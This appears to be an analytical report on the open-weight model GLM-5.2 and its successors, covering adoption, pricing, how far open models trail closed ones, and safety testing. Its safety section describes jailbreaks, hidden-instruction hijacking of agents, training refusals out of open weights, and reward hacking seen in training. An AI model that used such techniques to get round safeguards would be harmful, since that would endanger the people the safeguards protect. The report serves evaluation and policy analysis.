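This may explain why two accounts from July differ so much. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* reports that Chinese models held nine of the top ten places on OpenRouter and handled over 60% of the tokens American firms used there. Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* described the same month as "still early days in the U.S. for open models". Both can be right if OpenRouter's American customers are unusual. Foundation Capital also invests in startups that depend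 on cheap models and was arguing against a ban on Chinese ones.

The marketplace also leaves out much of GLM-5.2's use, including use by subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan, companies that run the weights on their own machines, and customers who go straight to a host. Lambert's trial through Fireworks would not have appeared in the rankings, and neither would Hugging Face's investigation of its break-in.

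Token counts are also a poor guide to spending. *AI Model Rankings*, a copy of OpenRouter's leaderboard page, warns that the rankings measure neither users nor spending. We can roughly convert tokens to dollars using the 25-step task from the section on cost, which takes about 0.9 million tokens and costs $0.48. At that rate, 570 billion tokens a day would cover about 640,000 tasks a day and cost $110 million a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter was $67 billion. Even if GLM-5.2's use outside OpenRouter were ten times its use there, customers would be spending less than 2% as much on it as on Anthropic's products.

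### What the hosts reported

Fireworks handles far more tokens than OpenRouter. An undated company profile, *Fireworks AI*, reports that it handled over 10 trillion a day early in the year. By 21 August it was handling over 40 trillion a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues, or about five times OpenRouter's total. They note that this was twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March, but OpenAI's volume had presumably grown by August.

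Fireworks' revenue also grew quickly. According to the profile, it rose 416% in a year to an annualised $315 million or so early in 2026. At that pace, it would have reached roughly $820 million by August. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) reports that both Fireworks and its competitor Together AI had passed $1 billion by then. Growth may therefore have sped up, but the starting figure comes from a weak source, and these figures don't show in which month any speedup happened.

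Investors expected rapid growth before GLM-5.2 existed. Fireworks was worth $4 billion in the profile, and it was already in talks at $15 billion when Maheshwari's *The Inference Market Map* surveyed the industry around the start of June. It closed the round in July at $17.5 billion, according to Dina (2026), *Fireworks raises $1.5bn to build specialized intelligence*. Most of the increase therefore came before anyone outside Z.ai had used the model.

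The hosts' totals don't say which models customers used, but Fireworks' figures put a rough limit on GLM-5.2's share. Revenue of $1 billion a year from 40 trillion tokens a day works out at

$1,000,000,000 / (365 × 40,000,000) ≈ $0.07 per million tokens.

GLM-5.2's cheapest tokens, cached input, cost $0.26 per million at the standard price. Even if customers had bought nothing but these from Fireworks, GLM-5.2 could have made up at most about a quarter of the tokens. Its real share was probably far lower, because its other tokens cost more and other models also brought in revenue. But large customers may get discounts or rent whole machines, which would raise the limit.

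By November, Fireworks was handling over 40 trillion tokens a day on models that customers had adapted, more than twice as many as in the summer. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, guessed that Fireworks' daily total would be well above 100 trillion. He saw an uptick after GLM-5.2, but growth had already been close to exponential. He called all the measures of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". The big cloud companies, which probably host much of this use, don't report it by type of model.

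An engineer at Databricks, which sells data and AI services to large companies, gave more specific but anecdotal evidence, writing on X that more corporations were asking Databricks to serve GLM-5.2 for their internal use. Lambda, which rents out computing power for AI, repeats this in *GLM 5.2: a new rise of open-weight agentic models*. The article also quotes alphaXiv, whose research tool reproduces the results of new papers, as calling GLM-5.2 the first open model it had tried in the tool that was "proven capable for real research tasks".

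Lambda describes a setup in which an expensive "driver" model plans and reviews the work, and cheaper subagents carry out parts of it. Teams had often tried earlier open models in both roles and gone back to a closed one within weeks. Several labs were now keeping GLM-5.2 as a subagent, but still not as the driver. Lambda sells the hardware that GLM-5.2 needs, so it has an incentive to praise the model, which makes its admission about the driver role more believable. Brand had recommended the same setup in July, with Kimi K3 as the driver.

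### Which companies switched, and to what

On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report by their Republican chairmen on American companies' use of Chinese models. They had examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. None of the three is a known case of a company switching to GLM-5.2:

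| Company | Chinese model | Use | Known since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Alibaba's Qwen, customised | Customer support | 2025 |
| Anysphere | A Kimi base model from Moonshot | Composer 2, Cursor's own coding model | March 2026 |
| DoorDash | Kimi K2.6, among 25 model families | Lower-level AI work | July 2026 |

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb's assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that another Qwen model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Lambert had long expected open models to win this kind of narrow, repetitive work, which doesn't require a general agent. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reports that Airbnb launched its service agent in 2025.

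Composer 2 is harder to reconcile with Lambert's account. Anysphere trained an open model, Kimi, further and released it as a coding agent three months before GLM-5.2. It told customers that Composer 2 performed comparably to the best American models for much less money, and acknowledged using Kimi only after an outside developer had identified it. Composer 2 shows that one route from open weights to a commercial coding agent was already working. It doesn't contradict Lambert's claim that GLM-5.2 was the first open model to feel right as downloaded, since Anysphere did a lot of training of its own.

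Published accounts of DoorDash's model use mention Kimi K2.6 but not GLM-5.2, though the company may also have used GLM-5.2. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reports that DoorDash's AI lab found both Kimi K2.6 and Claude Fable 5 better and cheaper than the Anthropic models it had relied on. DoorDash was therefore adopting a Chinese model and a newer Claude model at the same time.

The figure of 25 model families also includes any that DoorDash may have used only lightly. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) explains that DoorDash counted every family on which it had spent at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. That is enough for about 11,000 average GLM-5.2 tasks, which is little for a company of that size. DoorDash said it could replace most of these models almost immediately, but that one, which is built into a larger system, might take six months.

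The chairmen also report that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository over the preceding year. Downloads are an even rougher measure of use than tokens, because a hosting company can download GLM-5.2 once and serve it to thousands of customers, while a student may download five small Qwen models and never use them.

Other executives have praised Chinese models, but their comments don't show that they switched to GLM-5.2. Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies* quotes a CNBC story in which the heads of Coinbase and the startup Lindy recommend Chinese models for cutting costs, but the story doesn't name the models. According to TBPN Digest, David Heinemeier Hansson, founder of the software company 37signals, had made Kimi K2 his "daily driver" in February. In June, Velloso called GLM-5.2 the first open model to deserve that same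 phrase.

### Did closed labs lose revenue or cut prices?

Anthropic kept growing, as Lambert had said it would, but its growth slowed. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, reports that Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $16.8 billion in the third. Quarterly growth fell from about 147% to 45%, and the dollar increase fell from about $6.9 billion to $5.2 billion.

The timing is consistent with GLM-5.2 taking some of Anthropic's business, but too much else changed that quarter for the figures to establish it. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, Kimi K3 followed about a week later, and no company of Anthropic's size can keep more than doubling every three months. The restriction on Fable 5 is a less likely cause of the slowdown. It fell entirely within the second quarter, so the lost sales should have made third-quarter growth look better by comparison, unless customers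 who left in June stayed away.

Patience adds, citing the Wall Street Journal, that two customers provided about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year. Lambert had expected the pressure to come from organisations with very large bills. A customer paying well over a billion dollars in six months has a strong reason to test an open alternative, and can use the result to negotiate a discount even if it never switches. Patience makes a similar argument about the whole market, that open models "don't need to win market share to set the price". Such discounts would not appear in list prices or OpenRouter's rankings. But Anthropic reported an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter, so if open models were limiting its prices, they had not yet made it unprofitable by that measure.

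Customers got more for their money from the closed labs after June. GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort nearly matched GLM-5.2 at about 40% of the cost per task, and by August Cloutier and colleagues noted that providers were giving out "usage resets", which let subscribers who had used up their allowance start again early. But OpenAI had good reason to undercut Anthropic even without GLM-5.2, and GPT-5.6 came out too soon after GLM-5.2 to be mainly a response to it. Micah Hill-Smith, the head of Artificial Analysis, told Axios in July that the closed labs' own costs were falling, which would allow lower prices even without new competition.

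The best open models became more expensive. GLM-5.2's June prices for new input and output were between 15% and 28% of those for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model at 60% of the closed leader's price, for a score three points lower. Prices rose partly because Kimi K3 is very large and expensive to run.

The chip shortage that Lambert described in November is another reason. It gave hosts little need to compete on price, and some appeared to be earning very large margins. Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, concluded that open models were still far from a commodity, and that closed labs would win through their larger scale if this continued. By his account, the price competition he had expected in June had barely begun.

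### What Z.ai gained

Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*, links to an earlier South China Morning Post report that the stock of Zhipu (Z.ai) soared after it published the GLM-5.2 weights. The price reflects what shareholders hoped the company would earn, but heavy use of an open model need not produce much income for its developer. Under the MIT licence, Fireworks or Databricks can sell access to GLM-5.2 without paying Z.ai. Airbnb and DoorDash told the House investigators that they had never paid a Chinese model developer.

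Later licences suggest that the developers see this as a problem. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, notes that Moonshot requires hosting companies with more than $20 million in revenue to reach a separate agreement before selling access to Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 is free for most users, but companies above $10 billion must go through a security review. The House chairmen argue that state funds and subsidised computing help Chinese labs sustain heavy losses while charging so little. If so, some of the price pressure on American labs would last only as long as that support.

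### How much of the growth was due to GLM-5.2?

The restriction on Fable 5 probably helped GLM-5.2 find its first users, but it can't explain why use stayed high through July and August. The restriction may also have had a lasting effect by showing companies that they can lose access to a closed model overnight. Axios found that many companies did not want to depend on one or two suppliers.

The general growth of agents explains much more. According to Activant Capital, Amazon's cloud business served more tokens in the first three months of 2026 than in its entire history before that. With the market growing that fast, open models would have had impressive usage figures in the autumn even if their quality had not improved.

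GLM-5.2 was also the best open model only briefly. By 21 July, five weeks after Z.ai published the weights, Axios wrote that the conversation centred on Kimi K3. When Cloutier and colleagues declared a "breakout period" for open models in August, they credited Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Moonshot released K3's weights at the end of July, so without GLM-5.2 programmers would have waited about six more weeks for an open model at least as good.

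Lambert was right that use of open models would rise very quickly, but most of the measured rise came from cheap models doing easy work, and it had begun months before GLM-5.2. Some users did follow his reasoning and hand an open model jobs they would have trusted only to Claude. Examples include alphaXiv and the teams that kept GLM-5.2 as a subagent, but nobody has published a figure for how common such cases are. In mid-November, Lambert described the open-model economy as in its "nascency" and wrote that a lot still had to go right before it became "a meaningful economic engine".

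## How far behind closed models were open ones before and after GLM-5.2?

After each strong open release, people argue about how many months it trails the closed models. In a July podcast with Lambert, Brand complained that one side picks benchmarks that put the new model at the frontier, and the other replies with one that puts it a year behind. Both may be quoting real results, because the number of months depends on the test and on when the closed labs released their models.

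### How to count the months

The usual method is to take the open model's score, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and subtract the release dates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. Four of its scores make a good example:

| Model | Type | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
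| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
| GLM-5.1 | Open | 7 April 2026 | 149.94 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 |

GPT-5 was the first closed model to reach GLM-5.1's score, so GLM-5.1 was 243 days behind, or eight months. Kimi K2.6 came out 13 days after GLM-5.1 and scored 1.7 points more, which put it above GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to reach Kimi K2.6's score, so Kimi K2.6 was 153 days behind, or five months.

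Those 1.7 points shortened the gap by three months because no closed model had set a new high between August and November. With 0.07 more points, GLM-5.1 would have been 140 days behind instead of 243. Epoch's margin of error for GLM-5.1, from 147.6 to 157.1, is far wider than that difference.

The method also tends to favour open models. It treats Kimi K2.6 as if it had equalled Gemini 3 Pro, which scored almost two points higher. If closed models had improved steadily between August and November instead of in one jump, they would have reached Kimi K2.6's score around 24 September, and the gap would be 6.8 months.

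The choice of test can matter as much. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured GLM-5.2's hacking skills in two ways. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks, which put it four months behind. In a longer test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which put it nearly seven months behind. It matched Opus 4.6's progress up to step 11 and then stalled.

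AISI treats the longer test as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than there are short tasks. The results also don't show whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't keep a long plan going. But the longer test is closer to what people want from an agent, and the larger gap is consistent with GLM-5.2's weaker results on some long coding projects.

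Comparing release dates can also misstate the gap, because some labs hold finished models longer than others. Lambert argued in *GLM-5.3*, his August post on Z.ai's next model, that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic spend months on testing. The Chinese labs can use those months to keep improving. Cloutier and colleagues reply that such delays are nothing new, since OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days after it finished training. They suppose that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, 114 days before it released Claude Fable 5. On that assumption, an open model that matched Fable 5 on 1 December would be less than six months behind Fable 5's release but nine and a half months behind the end of training. The release date is the right one for a customer choosing a model, but the training date is better for judging how far ahead Anthropic's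 researchers are.

### Estimates from before GLM-5.2

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points on its index. By 29 May 2026, the average for the year so far was four months, or 8 points, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

The four-month lag makes open models seem closer to closed ones than the 8-point gap does. Epoch compares 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The lag is measured from the release of the first closed model to match the open one, so it doesn't reflect how far closed models have advanced since then.

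A separate analysis that spring used 17 individual benchmarks instead of one index. On most of them, the analysts marked a threshold at every five percentage points. They then measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model doing so, which gave about 110 usable measurements. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 crossed the same ones 4.3 months later. In 2026, the gap was roughly 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones, whose questions the testers don't publish.

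The most likely reason is that developers can prepare for a public test, and Lambert suspected that Chinese labs did this slightly more than American ones. The questions and answers may also end up in the training data by accident. The analysts suspected that the gap was even larger in real work, because private tests also contain the kinds of task that labs train on and because closed labs learn more from paying customers.

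There are other possible reasons:

- People who run private tests often avoid sending their questions to a Chinese developer and use another host instead. If that host has set the model up badly, the open model scores lower than it should.
- All three benchmarks in the analysis that measure reasoning are private. Open models may simply be weaker at reasoning.
- OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which could have raised the closed scores.

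These could explain part of the difference, though probably not a factor of nearly two. But the gaps on public and private tests were both smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. Public tests may therefore show the direction of change fairly well even if they understate the size of the gap.

Cloutier and colleagues see the opposite trend. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open models take half as long to catch up in each new one. On their tests, open models took 8.5 months to match o1 and 4.8 to match Opus 4.5. But the 8.5 months are counted to an updated version of R1 from May 2025, because the original scored 12 points below o1. If the original R1 counts as having caught up, as it does on several thresholds in the 17-benchmark analysis, the catch-up time did not halve, since open models took 4.3 months to match o1 and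 4.8 to match Opus 4.5 in 2026.

GLM-5.2 didn't clearly shorten the gap between open and closed models. On Cloutier and colleagues' tests it passed GPT-5.2 after six months, and CAISI also found its overall ability similar to GPT-5.2's. Lambert's figure of 204 days and Mowshowitz's of 4 to 7 months are similar. AISI did measure an improvement in hacking, where open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months. Elsewhere, GLM-5.2 seems to have trailed by about as much as its predecessors. An open model can cross a threshold of usefulness without the gap shrinking if closed models crossed it first and open models keep improving.

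### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Fortune (2026) gives its size as 2.7 trillion parameters, more than three times GLM-5.2's, and reports Moonshot's claim that the model performed "competitively" with Fable 5.

Tests give conflicting results on that claim. Cloutier and colleagues write that K3 may outscore Fable 5 on their combination of agent benchmarks, though they still prefer Fable for their own work. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which is designed for comparing models over time. On that index, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Moonshot had planned to publish them on 27 July, 95 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Fable 5 had been out for less than 50 days by then, so K3 can't have matched it on this index.

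Brand's experience agrees with the lower estimate. He used K3 on Prime Intellect's software and put it at about the level of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. Its code was simpler and easier to read than Codex's, but when he had Codex check it, Codex found edge cases that K3 had missed. He thought K3 was good enough to run and monitor experiments, whereas he had rated GLM-5.2 as suitable mainly for clean-up and routine jobs. K3 was slow because Moonshot's servers were overloaded. Lambert expected K3's size to delay its wider use by perhaps a month, since hosts would need time to get it running efficiently.

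GLM-5.3 followed in August and was better at agent work without being larger. Z.ai wrote that "scaling post-training is all we did", and said it had used more practice environments, more varied tasks and more computing power. GLM-5.3 had less than a third of K3's parameters. Lambert judged it more or less at the frontier on agentic coding benchmarks, ahead of K3 on many and ahead of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on some. He said his first reaction was disbelief.

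He also thought GLM-5.3 was probably narrower than Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI and Anthropic have to serve customers with many uses, while Z.ai can concentrate on the most valuable ones. GLM-5.3 also can't take images as input. So Z.ai had caught up on the kind of work that agent benchmarks measure, but probably not on everything people do with Claude.

In October, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site iFeng, described more than two months in which new Chinese models attracted almost no attention while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released one flagship after another. Some readers took the lull as proof that Chinese labs had depended on copying American models.

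Moonshot narrowed the gap between open and closed models on 23 October with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It scored 65.7 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Claude Opus 5.5 led with 66.4. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it also scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, second to Opus 5.5 at 58. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53. Before Kimi K3.1 Pro's release, the best open model had trailed the best closed one by 12 points.

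K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million new input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. That is half the price of Opus 5.5, but the output price is more than twice GLM-5.2's at launch. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November.

### The gap at the end of 2026

Raschka calculated how far behind several open models were on the day their weights came out:

| Model | Weights released | Days behind | Months behind |
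|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 130 | 4.3 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 | 3.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 | 2.1 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 | 5.7 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro had the smallest gap in this list, but it was only a week smaller than Llama 3.1's more than two years earlier. The gap has gone up and down without a clear trend.

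It also grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, or about the three months that Raschka gives as the latest figure. Jamie Dborin, founder of Doubleword, had predicted in an undated blog post, *Prediction*, that a frontier open model would come out that day, but none did.

Measured in points, the gap between open and closed models had widened again. EconoTimes (2026) puts K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the Intelligence Index, compared with 3 in October. Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in that index, so the two figures may not be on the same scale. But the gap is also large on the Progress Index, where K3.1 Pro scores 337 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 368.

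Tests of particular skills show larger gaps than Raschka's three months. In September, Epoch published a test that asks models about photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly, and found that open models were about seven months behind. GLM-5.2 accepts only text, so it could not have taken the test.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch's Barry, found in October that GLM-5.3 was the best open model at hacking tasks, matching closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, restate this as a comparison with closed models from "6-7 months ago", which suggests Epoch was counting back from October. If so, the gap was only four to five months when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Raschka's smallest figure for K3.1 Pro is counted from the day its weights came out, so part of the apparent difference between the gaps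 in hacking and general ability comes from the starting date.

Some of the rest may come from the difference between public and private tests. If the Progress Index behaves like the public benchmarks in the spring analysis, a three-month gap on it would correspond to five or six months on private tests. This conversion is rough and based on older models, but it is a more cautious guide for a company whose work is very different from benchmark tasks.

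### Was GLM-5.2 the first of many?

Lambert expected more credible open agents to follow GLM-5.2, and they did. By December, Moonshot, Amazon and Z.ai had each released an open model at least as strong. The later models were also less far behind closed ones. K3.1 Pro was two months behind, compared with four to seven months for GLM-5.2.

"Many" here still refers to only a few labs. In July, Lambert and Brand put only Moonshot and Z.ai in their top group of open developers, with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team close behind. The autumn lull showed how much depended on Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot released K3 too soon after GLM-5.2 to have started it in response, so Moonshot's successes don't show that GLM-5.2 caused anything.

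"First" still rests on how the models felt to use, since Kimi K2.6 had already passed Opus 4.5 on benchmarks in April.

### How the forecasts turned out

On 26 May, Lambert wrote in Interconnects, "I don't expect an open-weights Mythos this year". He meant Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and offered only to selected security partners because it could build complete, working cyberattacks on its own. Lambert had spoken to most of the leading Chinese labs and thought they lacked the resources to scale up training as the American labs had. Alibaba and ByteDance had more money but were more cautious about safety.

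He was wrong within about three months. By October, Lambert (2026) held in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3 had crossed Mythos's capability threshold "by all measures". Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had reached a similar view in September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, they compare GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview and write that similarly capable models "have now arrived".

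Lambert and Anthropic both had a reason to rate GLM-5.3 highly. Lambert was arguing that an open Mythos would have done less harm than people feared, and Anthropic was warning about open models without safeguards. Epoch has less at stake, and its estimate of six to seven months is roughly consistent with theirs. Counting back from mid-October gives a date between mid-March and mid-April, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April.

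Lambert seems to have misjudged what a Chinese lab would need. He expected it to require training on a much larger scale, but Z.ai succeeded with more post-training of a model it already had.

The second forecast came from Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder. Shen reports that in June Elon Musk guessed China would have a rival to Fable 5 in the first quarter of 2027, and Tang answered that it could come before the end of 2026. Tang was right if the standard is benchmark scores. On the Progress Index, the first closed model to reach K3.1 Pro's score was Fable 5.1, so K3.1 Pro must have passed Fable 5. K3.1 Pro's weights were public by 4 November, though Musk and Tang were discussing a Chinese model, not necessarily an open one. Daily use is a stricter standard, but Cloutier and colleagues' preference for Fable 5 over K3 dates from August, before K3.1 Pro existed, so it isn't evidence against Tang's forecast.

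Lambert also guessed in July that an American company would join the top group of open developers by late November, most likely Nvidia, Thinking Machines or Reflection. His date was nearly right, but the company was Amazon, which published Ergo's weights on 1 December. Ergo's score was one that Fable 5 had been the first closed model to reach.

Mowshowitz bet against Z.ai itself matching Fable 5 by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, he is probably ahead. GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 on some coding benchmarks, but it scored below Ergo on the Artificial Analysis index, and Ergo scored no higher than Fable 5 on the Progress Index. If the two indices rank the models alike, GLM-5.3 is somewhat weaker than Fable 5 overall. Z.ai's best chance of matching Fable 5 in time was GLM-5.5, which was still overdue at the end of November.

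## What does an open agent this capable change for safety and regulation?

In June, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that "our default position should be to cheer for open models", because society gains when cheap intelligence spreads widely, but he worried about how governments would react to GLM-5.2. Z.ai had released the model while Claude Fable 5 was under export controls, and he expected people to associate it permanently with Fable and Mythos. He acknowledged that nobody yet knew how well GLM-5.2 could hack, though he thought hacking ability would rise along with other capabilities. If nothing changed, he thought the US government might one day decide that a Chinese open model was not safe for the public.

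Lambert also found an openly available model of Mythos's class frightening. But he feared a ban more, because closed models controlled by one or two companies might then become 10 or 100 times better within two years.

### What a developer gives up

The developer of a closed model can monitor for misuse, screen requests, ban accounts, fix failed safeguards, or withdraw the model. All of these require control of the servers that run the model, which Anthropic had when it suspended Fable 5. Z.ai could have closed its own service, but it could not have deleted anyone else's copy of GLM-5.2. The UK's AISI describes this loss of control as permanent.

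A developer can train an open model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. In their report for the House Homeland Security Committee, the two House chairmen who investigated Chinese models estimated that stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3 would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

Restrictions on closed models also fail. Lambert pointed out that unauthorised users regularly got hold of Mythos Preview or talked closed models out of their safeguards, which is called jailbreaking. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can fix their models after such a discovery, but the developer of an open model can only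 improve the next one.

### What testers found in GLM-5.2

Z.ai published 19 capability scores for GLM-5.2, but CAISI found no results from the company on hacking, safeguards or resistance to attack. The Next Web adds that Z.ai published no safety framework, a document explaining which dangers a developer tests for and how it will respond to them. Z.ai did disclose the reward hacking it saw in training. Outsiders had to do the rest of the testing after the model was released, too late for their results to affect the release.

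CAISI ran two hacking tests. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, and CTF-Archive is a set of difficult security puzzles. The scores are percentages:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

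GLM-5.2 was clearly weaker than the closed models. But CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards for these tests, so an ordinary customer would get less help from them than CAISI did. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets all of its ability, so the practical gap for a criminal may be smaller than the one in the table.

GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how a request was worded. CAISI sent it 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, even when the testers added a public jailbreak. It never refused CAISI's ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building attacks but don't state a malicious purpose. The nonprofit SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking or potentially harmful biology, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. These results are consistent if SaferAI's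 tasks also lacked an openly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2's willingness to do such tasks also made it useful to Hugging Face's defenders after the break-in at the company.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI measured whether it answered and in how much detail but didn't check accuracy, so we can't tell from the result how much the answers would help someone.

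CAISI's most favourable finding was about hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that an agent will read. None of the public attacks that CAISI tried succeeded against GLM-5.2. It also resisted attacks that an automated system kept refining for longer than other open models did, though not for as long as the American closed models. This may matter more than refusals to a company that lets an agent read its email, because the company has no reason to remove a protection it wants.

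AISI's hacking tests put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the closed frontier. The simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the intruder, so progress on them overstates what a model would achieve against a well-defended company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found the model stronger on self-contained technical tasks than on multi-stage attacks or open-ended research on real targets.

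A long simulated attack cost AISI about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Either sum is trivial for a criminal who expects to steal millions, so the lack of monitoring is probably a bigger attraction of GLM-5.2 than its lower price.

### Did GLM-5.2 beat Claude at finding flaws?

A test by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, did more than any other result for GLM-5.2's reputation in security. It covers one class of flaw, the insecure direct object reference (IDOR), in which a program returns a record without checking that the user is entitled to it. For example, a customer might change the order number in a web address and see a stranger's order. These flaws are hard to find automatically because the code lacks a check but contains nothing suspicious.

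Semgrep scored each scan with F1, which combines precision (the share of reported flaws that are real) and recall (the share of real flaws that the scan reports):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A scan that reports ten flaws, six of them real, in code that contains 20 has a precision of 60%, a recall of 30% and an F1 of 40%. That is about what GLM-5.2 achieved, as Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) reports:

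| Model | Harness | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Semgrep's own | 61% |
| Opus 4.8 | Semgrep's own | 53% |
| GLM-5.2 | Simple, with a prompt | 39% |
| Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 37% |
| Opus 4.8/4.7 | Claude Code | 28% |
| MiniMax M3 | Simple, with a prompt | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 20% |

Semgrep's headline comparison lists Claude Code at 32%, a figure that is not in its table and may be a rough average of the two Claude results, 37% and 28%. GLM-5.2 scored two points higher than the better of those results.

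The table is weak evidence about which model is better. Semgrep's harness lists the places where a program accepts requests and points the model at them. Opus 4.8 scored 25 points higher in that harness than the Opus entry did in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 gained 41 points in the same way. GLM-5.2 and the Claude models ran in different harnesses, and that difference could easily outweigh a lead of two or even 11 points. Semgrep also warned that this was one task, one dataset and one run. The result does support the narrower claim that GLM-5.2 could find real flaws of this type with very little help, for about $0.17 each.

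A month later, Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) tested whether the models were reasoning about the code or recognising familiar snippets. Semgrep took its most difficult code collection, repaired the flaws that models had reported, and scanned again to see whether the reports disappeared. It also renamed everything in the code to see whether the reports stayed. GLM-5.2 did well on both checks, so its score did not come simply from recognising familiar snippets.

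But no model found many of the 27 known flaws. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 each caught about 14% in a single scan, and every model in the main comparison missed the same 19. GLM-5.2's reports varied, and it found about six flaws over five scans, while Opus reported nearly the same four each time. Someone who scans repeatedly and sifts the results therefore gets a little more from GLM-5.2, whether they are a company checking its own code or an attacker checking someone else's. Over repeated scans, GLM-5.2 found 22% of these flaws but under 6% of another class of flaw in the same code.

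Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* reports that closed models led the test again by August, with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna on top, and that GLM-5.3 matched Opus 4.8 for about a seventh of the cost.

### GLM-5.3 and the autumn

Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3, which it had deliberately trained to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, and gave selected security partners early access. This gave the partners two weeks to find and repair flaws, but any refusals Z.ai added in that time were as easy to remove after the release as GLM-5.2's.

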